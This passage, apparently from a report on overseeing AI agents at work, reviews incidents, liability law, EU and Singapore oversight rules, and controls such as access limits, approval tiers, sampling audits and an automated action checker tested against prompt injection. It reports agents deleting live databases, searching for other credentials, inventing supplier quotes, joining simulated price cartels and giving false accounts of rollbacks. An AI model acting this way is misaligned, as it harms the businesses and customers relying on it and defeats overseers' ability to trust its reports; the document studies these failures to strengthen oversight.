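In both database cases, people also relied on a boundary between test and live systems that didn't protect the live one. Lemkin assumed Replit had such a boundary, while PocketOS had one but left a key that worked on both systems in a file. The problem took a different form with Summer Yue's agent, which behaved well in a test inbox but not in the real one. A boundary protects the live system while an agent is being tested, but passing the test doesn't make it safe to give the agent access to the live system.

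People then took reports on trust. A false statement about whether a rollback will work is especially dangerous because the user is alarmed and has to decide what to do. The same applies to a false citation in a filing due that afternoon. The user could quickly check the first by trying the restore button and the second by searching a library of court decisions, without having to judge whether the AI sounds reliable.

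It was often unclear who should have done the checking. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while Railway pointed to the choice of token. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, whose model the agent used. The Mississippi judge pointed to a clerk. A Colorado lawyer who had filed fake cases falsely blamed an intern. Which party has to pay is a legal question, but the practical problem was that no particular person had the job of testing the backups or looking up the cases beforehand.

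Most of the repairs changed the systems around the model. Railway's delay on deletions works regardless of why an agent sends the command, and it also protects people who make the same mistake. A better model might not have guessed that the volume belonged to the test environment, but PocketOS was already paying for one of the strongest available.

### What case reports leave out

These cases show that a kind of failure can happen, and often how, but not how frequently, because nobody knows how much work went right. The 2,184 bad court filings in the database would be about 1% of AI-assisted filings if people made 200,000 of them, and about 0.01% if they made 20 million.

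The growth in cases is equally hard to interpret. US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers now use AI, but judges have also learned to look for fake citations and write about them, so the number of cases could rise even if the share of faulty filings falls. Charlotin's list also counts court decisions, including those that only gave a warning, and leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed.

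Adding up several databases doesn't solve this. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts both suspected and confirmed cases, whereas Charlotin mostly requires a court to have found or implied that a party relied on fabricated material. The same case can appear in both. Canada's 284 decisions come from another list with its own rules.

Firms seem to experience many more incidents with agents than become public. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* started from more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses between September 2023 and May 2026, 188 of which involved no attacker. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47% of respondents said they had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In its second survey, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause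 Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*, the share was about two thirds.

Much of the difference may be due to non-disclosure, since firms have reasons to keep failures quiet. But a survey respondent might also count an agent that opened the wrong folder as an incident, while Cyera looked for actual damage. Security vendors commissioned or helped to run both surveys, and Cyera also sells protection against agents. None of the figures is a rate of incidents per thousand agents or per million actions, which a firm would need to compare its own record with others.

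Incident databases can contain mistakes even about well-known cases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. An AI system writes the summaries in the OECD's entries from news articles, and early news of this case came from a post that Crane wrote before the recovery. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page mentions the recovery. A count of permanent data losses based only on the OECD's summary would wrongly include this case.

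Sometimes it isn't clear that an agent was responsible. In October 2026 a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before broadcast. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. Both accounts could be partly right, since a person may have given an agent access it should not have had. Without the server's records, outsiders can't tell whether this was an agent failure.

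The published cases also lean towards failures that are sudden, strange or easy to prove. A deleted database is newsworthy, and anyone can confirm that a court case does not exist. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 had quoted a false soda price to a supplier in Vending-Bench because it had kept everything the model had read. A real supplier who matched such a quote would have no reason to report it, and the buyer's accounts would show only a discount.

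## What the law asks of a business that lets an agent act

A supplier who found out that an agent had invented a rival quote would have to sue the business that used the agent, or perhaps the developer. The supplier could not sue the agent itself, because courts do not treat an AI model as a person and it has no money to pay damages. Courts and lawmakers mostly agree that some person or company is responsible for what an agent does, but it is much less settled which one is responsible and how closely anyone has to watch the agent.

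### Promises, contracts and harm

The best-known ruling involves a chatbot that only gave advice. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a customer booked a flight after his grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot suggested that he could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline did not allow. Air Canada denied responsibility for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal disagreed and awarded him C$650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares. According to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

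The decision does not bind other courts. *A Word of Caution*, a note by the law firm McMillan, adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The reasoning still applies easily to agents, because the tribunal treated the chatbot like any other part of the airline's website. The customer also did not have to prove that anyone had lied. A shop could lose on the same ground if its agent wrongly tells customers that a charger has a safety certificate.

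The contracts an agent makes are usually binding too. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A United Nations model law from 2024 takes a similar approach, but it has no force until a country enacts it. If the shop's agent misreads the pack size and orders ten times too many chargers, the shop will probably have to pay, because the supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake. A customer who talked an agent into selling a MacBook for $5 would have a weaker case, since courts can refuse to enforce a deal when one side knew the other was mistaken.

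In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system also may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025) added this rule to the state's civil code as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, and they can argue that someone else was at fault. If an uncertified charger catches fire, the shop can't defend itself by saying that its agent chose the supplier on its own, but it could argue that the supplier forged the certificate. An injured customer still has to establish a legal claim, such as negligence, so AB 316 doesn't impose the strict liability that Catalini and colleagues recommend.

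The European Union is moving closer to strict liability for developers. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. A person can claim for injury, property damage or lost data without proving that the developer was careless, but has to show that the product was defective. A supplier who loses money because of a false quote cannot claim under the directive.

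### Amazon and Perplexity

It is sometimes hard to decide who acted. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account when the user asks. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

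Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026. In the court's view, Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed this. McCarthy (2026) explains the reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person who accessed Amazon was therefore the user, not Perplexity. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could turn ordinary users of agents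 into criminals.

The decision helped Perplexity but was less favorable to businesses that use agents, because the court's reasoning makes the user responsible for the visit. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users. If so, a shop whose agent ignores a website's ban might be liable even when the developer is not. Such bans are common, as ScrapeBench found for scraping.

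Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at how much a developer does to run the agent, since at some undefined point the developer could become the one who acts. A hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, already points that way. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that a job applicant could pursue a claim against Workday, which supplies screening software, on the theory that the company was the employers' agent in the ordinary legal sense. In May 2025 the judge let an age discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of a large group of applicants over 40. Neither decision found that the software had discriminated.

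The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to "access" under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. The ruling came early in the case. FindLaw, a legal information site, reports that on August 18 Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of these rules apply only after something has gone wrong. The EU AI Act also regulates oversight in advance, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, which are either safety components of regulated products (Annex I) or systems for sensitive uses (Annex III). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* lists employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services among the Annex III areas. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples. An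 agent that only buys phone chargers would not normally be high-risk, no matter how much it spends.

Article 14 covers design and applies to providers, roughly the developers of a system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

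The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers before using the system in their workplace, and inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. If a deployer has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must report this and stop using the system.

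Neither article sets a minimum share of decisions that a person must review or of errors they must catch. A deployer could appoint a qualified reviewer, give them 2,000 decisions a day and appear to comply, even though the reviewer could examine only a few. An authority might object that the reviewer lacked the "necessary support", but no court has yet decided how much support is enough.

The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Providers have to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but deployers control most of what wears reviewers down, such as workload and deadlines. Awareness may not be enough, since flawed recommendations misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

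According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025), overseers should be able to interpret outputs correctly and override decisions when necessary. A firm can easily document that its staff have an override button and have attended a course. To show that they press the button at the right moments, the firm would have to test them with planted errors. Staff can also have too little time to use a stop button, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

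Firms can't avoid these duties by adding a person to the process. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement is a requirement for high-risk systems and doesn't stop a system from counting as high-risk. The guidelines also treat connected agents as one system when their joint output serves a high-risk purpose. A firm therefore can't avoid the duties by having one agent read applications, another score them and a third write the rejections.

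Many business agents run on general-purpose products, which are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a product marketed for almost any task counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider excludes hiring and a shop uses the agent to screen applicants anyway, the shop may have changed the system's intended purpose. It could then take on the provider's duties as well, including the design requirements of Article 14, which a shop would have difficulty meeting.

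None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

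Some of the Act already applies, including a duty on deployers to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 amendments weakened this duty, which used to require deployers to ensure a sufficient level. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A recruiter who almost always follows an agent's ranking may therefore not count as meaningful human involvement.

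### Guidance written for agents

Regulators elsewhere have published advice that deals with agents directly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a ministry announcement, presents Singapore's framework as guidance for organisations. The current version is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency for information technology and media. It accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

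The framework instead recommends human approval at selected points, such as before payments, permanent deletions and decisions that could create liability. An agent should also need approval when it behaves unusually, for instance by opening a database outside its task. It should not have wider permissions than the person who authorised it. If the person who gives approval can't be reached, the system should refuse the action by default.

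IMDA also tells firms to check their reviewers. A reviewer who rarely overrides the agent or decides very quickly may be approving actions without checking them. Neither sign is conclusive, since a reviewer would also rarely override a very good agent. But this advice is more specific than anything in Articles 14 and 26, and a firm could start following it immediately.

One of the framework's case studies describes X0PA, a company whose agents help employers recruit. Human recruiters decide on the shortlist and the final choice, and they can see why the agent ranked candidates as it did. This follows Singapore's advice, but EU law would still class the product as high-risk. Recruiters who look only at the top of the ranking may miss a good candidate whom the agent placed near the bottom.

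In the United States, brokers must supervise their business, whatever technology they use. FINRA, which regulates them, applies its existing supervision rule, Rule 3110, to generative AI in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The rule requires each firm to have a supervisory system that is reasonably designed for its business. FINRA suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which model version they used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias.

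In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert lists risks specific to agents, including that they may act without human approval, act beyond the user's authority or reason in ways that are hard to trace. The article creates no new requirements, but a broker that let an agent trade without adequate supervision could breach Rule 3110, even though the rule doesn't mention agents.

| Source | Main point for a deployer | Force in December 2026 |
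|---|---|---|
| Air Canada ruling | A business answers for what its chatbot tells customers | Binds only the parties |
| AB 316 | "The AI did it by itself" is no defence | Binding in California |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | The user, not the developer, accessed the site | Appeals ruling on hacking laws only; Amazon sought a rehearing |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People must be able to oversee high-risk systems | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |
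| Commission's draft guidelines | Adding a person does not remove high-risk status | Not binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers must supervise their business | Binding on FINRA's members |
| FINRA's report and article on agents | Keep logs, test and monitor | No new duties |
| Singapore's framework | Require approval for risky actions and audit the reviewers | Guidance |

### One agent, three tasks, two jurisdictions

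Suppose the shop that sells phone chargers has branches in California and Ireland. One agent sets its prices, writes its adverts and screens its job applicants. The table lists the main laws that apply to each task and the records a compliance officer would need, though it is far from complete.

| Task | California | Ireland | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting prices | Federal and state laws against price-fixing; limits on price rises after a declared emergency | EU and Irish competition law; duty to disclose automated personalised prices | Every price change and the data behind it; all contact with competitors; any pricing software they share |
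| Writing adverts | Federal and state laws against deceptive advertising | Consumer Protection Act 2007; EU rules on discounts and environmental claims | Every version published; evidence for each claim; price history |
| Screening applicants | Federal and state discrimination law; state rules on automated hiring tools | Employment Equality Acts; GDPR; AI Act from December 2027 | Selection criteria; model version; the result for every applicant; changes made by reviewers |

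Only screening applicants is clearly high-risk under the AI Act. The shop could therefore meet all the Act's oversight duties without anyone checking the agent's prices or adverts.

Some breaches show up only when the officer combines records from different tasks. Suppose the agent sells a charger in Ireland for €15 for a few days, raises the price to €25, and two weeks later advertises it as "was €25, now €18". EU law requires shops to calculate an announced discount from their lowest price in the previous 30 days. That price was €15, so the offer is not a discount. The shop really charged both prices in the advert, so a reviewer needs the price history to see the problem. In California, the answer depends instead on whether the dollar equivalent of €25 was the prevailing market price at some point in the previous three months.

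Other breaches depend on events outside the shop. California generally bars sellers from raising the price of many goods by more than 10% after the authorities declare an emergency. An agent that raises prices when demand jumps might break this rule during a wildfire, and the new price would look ordinary to someone who didn't know about the declaration. The evidence of price-fixing is also outside the shop, in contact with competitors, as it was in the simulated cartels. Since January 2026, California's antitrust law has expressly covered agreements that work through a shared pricing algorithm, so the officer has to know whose software the competitors use.

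Discrimination in hiring may be visible only in totals. Suppose 500 people under 40 and 500 people over 40 apply, and the agent shortlists 100 of the younger applicants and 60 of the older ones. The older group's selection rate is 60% of the younger group's, below the 80% that US employers have long used as a warning level. If both groups were equally likely to be shortlisted, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. With 50 applicants in each group and shortlists of 10 and 6, the gap could easily be due to chance. A small shop might need years of records to detect the pattern, and those records still wouldn't show whether a lawful criterion, such as a required qualification, explained it.

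How long the shop keeps the records therefore matters. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring tools for four years. To compare applicants by ethnicity, the shop also needs sensitive data that EU law normally restricts. The EU's 2026 amendments allow deployers to process this data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

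US brokers already have to look for patterns when they check for market manipulation. FINRA criticises firms whose reviews miss patterns across several days or customers, and firms that don't devote enough staff and training to the alerts their systems produce. These findings are about trading in general, but an agent that makes thousands of small decisions creates the same problem.

The officer also needs evidence that the oversight took place. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof. A chart shows who was responsible for reviewing the shortlist, but not whether they opened any of the rejected applications.

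### Laws that depend on knowledge or intent

Many offences depend on what someone knew or meant. A false statement to a supplier is generally fraud only if the speaker knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. When an employee lies to get a discount, US law usually attributes the employee's knowledge to the company. If the law treats an agent as a tool, the agent has no knowledge to attribute. When Opus 5.5 invented a soda price in an email during the simulation, the true figure was in its context, but no person knew the email was false.

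The supplier may still have a civil claim. As the Air Canada case shows, a business can be liable for a careless misstatement without intent to deceive. A criminal case is harder because a prosecutor would need to show that a person intended the fraud or knowingly ran the risk, and a manager who never reads the agent's emails can honestly deny both. Requiring proof of knowledge can thus give firms a reason not to check what their agents do, although courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

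Singapore's highest court faced this problem with an older kind of program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether for about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that they rested on a mistake the seller must have known about. The two sides' programs had made the trades without anyone watching, so the majority looked at what the programmer had known and intended when writing the seller's program, and it let the trades stand.

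That approach suits a program whose author sets a fallback price in advance. It does not help much with a language model, because nobody at the developer or the shop decided beforehand that the agent would claim to pay $1.00 for a soda. A court could treat the agent's written reasoning as evidence of intent, but IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, and Opus 5.5's reasoning did not always reveal its lies.

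Price-fixing requires an agreement under US law. Two agents that each watch the other's prices and keep their own high may cost customers as much as a cartel would, but the law generally allows this if the agents never communicate.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in 2024 that the law should judge AI by objective standards, such as whether a reasonable person would have behaved the same way. Courts could then examine how the deployer chose, instructed and monitored the agent, without deciding what a model intended. Rule 3110 already applies this kind of standard to brokers, requiring reasonable supervision whether or not anyone knew of the breach. However, an objective standard may treat a careless firm and a dishonest one alike, and criminal law has good reasons to distinguish them.

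### Designing agents to refuse unlawful acts

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes building agents that refuse to break the law, rather than deciding afterwards who is to blame. They argue that an agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law, and they would place legal duties directly on agents. They mainly have in mind high-stakes settings such as government, and core parts of constitutional and criminal law, not every regulation that applies to a shop.

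O'Keefe and colleagues point out that much law depends on people's willingness to obey it. An official who wants to do something illegal usually needs subordinates to carry it out, and some will refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An agent that does whatever it is told has neither, so they call it an "AI henchman". Penalties for its user may not be enough if the user expects to escape detection or can't pay for the damage. A business's agent that refused to invent quotes would prevent lies that a reviewer would probably never find.

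One objection is that the law is often unclear, as it was for Project Vend's onion contract. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that language models can now interpret ordinary legal texts, so developers don't have to translate each law into code. But a model that can interpret a law may still lack the facts needed to apply it. For example, it may correctly identify that chargers need a safety certificate but be unable to tell whether the one in a supplier's email is genuine.

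Refusals also have drawbacks. An agent that refuses whenever it has doubts is useless to honest businesses, and they may switch to a less careful one. Some laws are unjust, and an agent that enforces every law would give a repressive government more reliable enforcement. Limiting the duty to a core set of laws reduces this danger, but then someone has to choose which laws to include. A company that sells agents in many countries would also have to decide which country's law an agent follows when the laws conflict.

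Another objection is that models already break laws they recognise, as Fable 5 did with price-fixing, so more legal knowledge would not be enough. Training might help, since Opus 5.5 avoided the cartels its predecessor joined, although it faced different rivals. The most promising place to start is therefore with clear prohibitions, such as bans on price agreements and invented quotes, where an agent can tell from its own actions whether it is breaking the rule.

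### How well models recognise legal problems

Tests from 2026 suggest that models are better at answering legal questions than at noticing when one arises. Ahuja's tools did well at classifying clients under European financial rules, but the task specified which rules to apply. No one told the agents in Project Vend which rules applied when they agreed to the onion contract.

ScrapeBench shows the same gap, since several agents respected a site's ban much more often once the prompt included the site's rules. A deployer can therefore improve compliance by giving the agent the relevant rule, but someone has to identify that rule first.

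A refusal may not show that the agent recognised a problem, either. When told to ignore the rules, Claude Opus 4.6 was only about 1% more likely to refuse a scraping job if the site banned scraping, so its refusals would have been almost useless to a manager as legal warnings.

Newer models are good at following a company's written rules, but they are not yet reliable. Gemini 4 Neon's scores on AutomationBench-AA imply that it broke a rule in roughly one in six of the objectives it completed. Those were office rules that a program could check, so the result doesn't measure how often the model would break discrimination or consumer law.

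The compliance officer in the example has to notice that an Irish discount rule applies, find the old prices and compare them with an advert that looks fine. No published test covers that whole job. A firm could build a small test of it from its own records by planting a few known breaches among lawful decisions and having a lawyer confirm the answers.

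## Methods for making oversight keep up

An agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, so nobody has to watch for that. Access limits like this don't depend on a reviewer's attention, and they leave approval, audits and automated checks to cover only what the agent can still do.

### Limits enforced outside the model

Applying least privilege starts with listing what the task needs. The shop's purchasing agent has to read the stock records, write to suppliers and pay them. It doesn't need customer addresses, the payroll or the power to change its own permissions. The shop can give it a read-only login for the stock records and a payment card with a $600 weekly limit, which the bank enforces whatever reasons the agent gives for spending more.

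Luo and Leon-Garcia propose a general version, in which a written specification lists the agents, tools and data in an application, what each may do, and when a person must approve an action. Separate software intercepts the agents' interactions, blocks whatever the specification doesn't permit and keeps a log. Narrower tools already exist, such as NVIDIA's OpenShell, which restricts the files, passwords and network addresses an agent can reach. Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype shows that software can enforce such limits, but it doesn't measure how many failures they prevent. The best evidence that they prevent failures still comes from cases like PocketOS, where an access token with narrower permissions would have stopped the deletion.

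Spending caps are the simplest limit. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, had full financial autonomy within limits set in advance, according to Forbes BiH's *Tri godine i budžet od 100.000 dolara*, a Bosnian report. Andon Labs gave its office agent, Bengt, email and spending without limits, and its founders say in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, that they watched it closely instead. Close watching is feasible for one agent in its owners' office. With fifty agents, even a weekly cap of $600 each allows $30,000 of bad purchases a week, so the firm also needs a cap on the total. A $600 limit on each payment is weaker still, because an agent can make ten payments of $590.

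A separate test system lets the agent work on a copy until someone moves the finished changes across. Where no copy is possible, a delay can make an action reversible, as Railway's 48-hour wait does for deletions. The shop could hold outgoing payments until the next morning. A delay only helps if someone checks the action before the delay ends, and it can't undo an email that a supplier has already read.

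Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes, isolated environments for running an agent, as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Staff who need the agent to do more are likely to widen its access. Some harmful actions require only the access the agent needs for its task. For example, a purchasing agent has to be able to email suppliers, and permission settings can't prevent it from including an invented quote.

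### Approval only for consequential steps

Tiered approval sorts an agent's possible actions into those it may never take, those that need a person's permission, and those it may take freely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes how three companies do this. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the platform engineering manager set his agent to ask before messaging another person. An engineer at Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, checks every action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure. Gusto also routes its plug-ins through a proxy that restricts what they can do.

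Before auto mode existed, a Nuro engineer built a filter in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. At the example firm, the other 10% would be 200 actions a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take nearly seven hours, or one full-time job instead of more than eight. The customer stories don't include a count of the harmful actions that got through.

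Human approval has stopped some bad actions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a vending agent that believed a customer had $1 million to spend on language-processing algorithms. It drafted an email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some, but a person reviewed the email and it was never sent. Like the $5 MacBook, this mistake was obvious without checking other records. An invented soda price would not be, so an approval prompt for a supplier email would have to show the quoted price next to the invoice it supposedly came from. Without the invoice, asking for approval less often would give the reviewer more time but no more information.

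Tiered approval also misses unlawful patterns such as discrimination, because a single rejected application or small price change would probably not need human approval.

### Audits by sample

Auditors can look for those patterns if they sample files of related messages instead of single messages. When a reviewer draws 5% of messages at random, the chance of seeing both the false soda quote from Vending-Bench and its invoice is only about 0.25%. If the firm groups everything about soda purchases in one file and the reviewer draws 5% of files, the chance rises to 5%, with about the same amount of reading. For hiring, the file would have to cover every applicant for a job.

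The auditor checks each claim in a random sample of files against its source, counts the faults and estimates the overall fault rate. A firm may also want to read every deal with a new supplier, but it should keep the random sample separate, because a sample of suspicious cases can't show how often ordinary ones go wrong.

Overseers can also monitor the notes that agents write for themselves. Andon Labs gave its vending agents a notebook, told them nobody else could read it, and then monitored it. This may reveal intentions that an agent keeps out of its messages, but only until a model infers that someone is reading its notes.

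Even a good audit finds most faults only after they have caused damage, so audits are more useful for helping a firm decide whether to change its agent or the agent's limits than for protecting any particular customer.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model decides whether to approve actions, in place of a person. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the developer can undo them. The model checks most other actions, including commands, web requests, plug-in calls and the creation of subagents. Users can exempt narrow types of command from the check, but auto mode ignores very broad exemptions, which nearly half of users had written.

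The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a dangerous action. It also removes the results of earlier tool requests, since a web page or file may contain prompt injection. When Anthropic included this material, the check did worse on a test of real dangerous actions.

In the check, the model first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if that answer is to block. The first pass alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduces this to 0.4%.

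More than twenty default rules cover actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company, weakening security and skipping a required review. The check also tests whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project, doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them from the shared server. An agent also may not search for other passwords after a failed login, which is how the PocketOS deletion began.

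When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if there is nobody to ask. The check never allows some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

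To defend against prompt injection, another program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control. When an agent hands work to a subagent, auto mode checks the assignment and later reviews everything the subagent did. That second check can only warn the main agent, which still receives the results.

### The evidence on auto mode

In Anthropic's tests of the original version, the check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had really attempted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards.

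At these rates, the check would wrongly stop about 8 of the example firm's 2,000 daily actions and let 3 or 4 of the 20 faults through. That is far better than a 5% human sample, which lets 19.4 through, but the estimate assumes that the faults are dangerous commands. The check would struggle to catch an invented quote, because Anthropic removes tool results to protect it from manipulation, and without them it can't verify facts. It would receive the email with the $1.00 soda price but not the invoice for $1.35.

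In the experiment with 1,053 testers, a later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research tested auto mode more deliberately by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check in response, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The stronger check also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Apollo had shared.

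The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored 7 or higher on a scale of 0 to 10, where 7 means something like deleting records from a live database. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity tested.

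All the sessions came from accounts that let the company use their data. Because the company's safety systems had already flagged these sessions, the percentages don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, that mode's rate of harm will look lower even if it is no safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it graded or how many the systems flagged in each mode.

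Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to measure resistance to prompt injection. The testers ran 72 scenarios in which a successful attack could have stolen data or money, repeating each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex programming tool with its own automatic review, 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded.

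| Model | No automated check | With its maker's automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% of attacks succeeded | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test gives little evidence of how much the check adds. OpenAI's check cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, although many still got through. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which should, if anything, have made them harder for Claude to resist. They used their own browser connection and left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also updated its automatic review by the time Anthropic published the results.

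The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, covered 72 distinct scenarios with ten attempts at each. Attempts at the same scenario are not independent, so the rule of three should be applied to the 72 scenarios, which means that up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still contain an attack that works. If all 720 attempts had been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%.

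In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most Claude apps for several plans, but its published safety data covers only programming. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much review a workflow needs

A firm that keeps some human review has to decide how much is enough. *READY or Not*, a September 2026 paper from Scale AI, offers a procedure for working this out. It treats the agent and its reviewers as one system and looks for the smallest amount of review that makes the whole system reliable enough. If the agent finishes a case before anyone decides whether to review it, the system's reliability is

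R = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those cases that are right, and h is the chance that a reviewed case ends up right.

The firm first runs the agent on cases with known answers and records the agent's stated confidence in each answer. It then picks a confidence threshold, so that answers above the threshold are accepted and a person reviews those below it. The threshold should send as few cases as possible to people while keeping reliability above the target by some margin. The firm then tests this threshold, unchanged, on new cases. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability is above the target.

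The paper demonstrates this on audits of hospital records. In one case, the agent has to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the patient's earlier creatinine level (a measure of kidney function), check the time of the scan, follow the later readings and apply the clinical definition. It answers yes, no or one of two kinds of "can't tell", and gives its confidence as a percentage.

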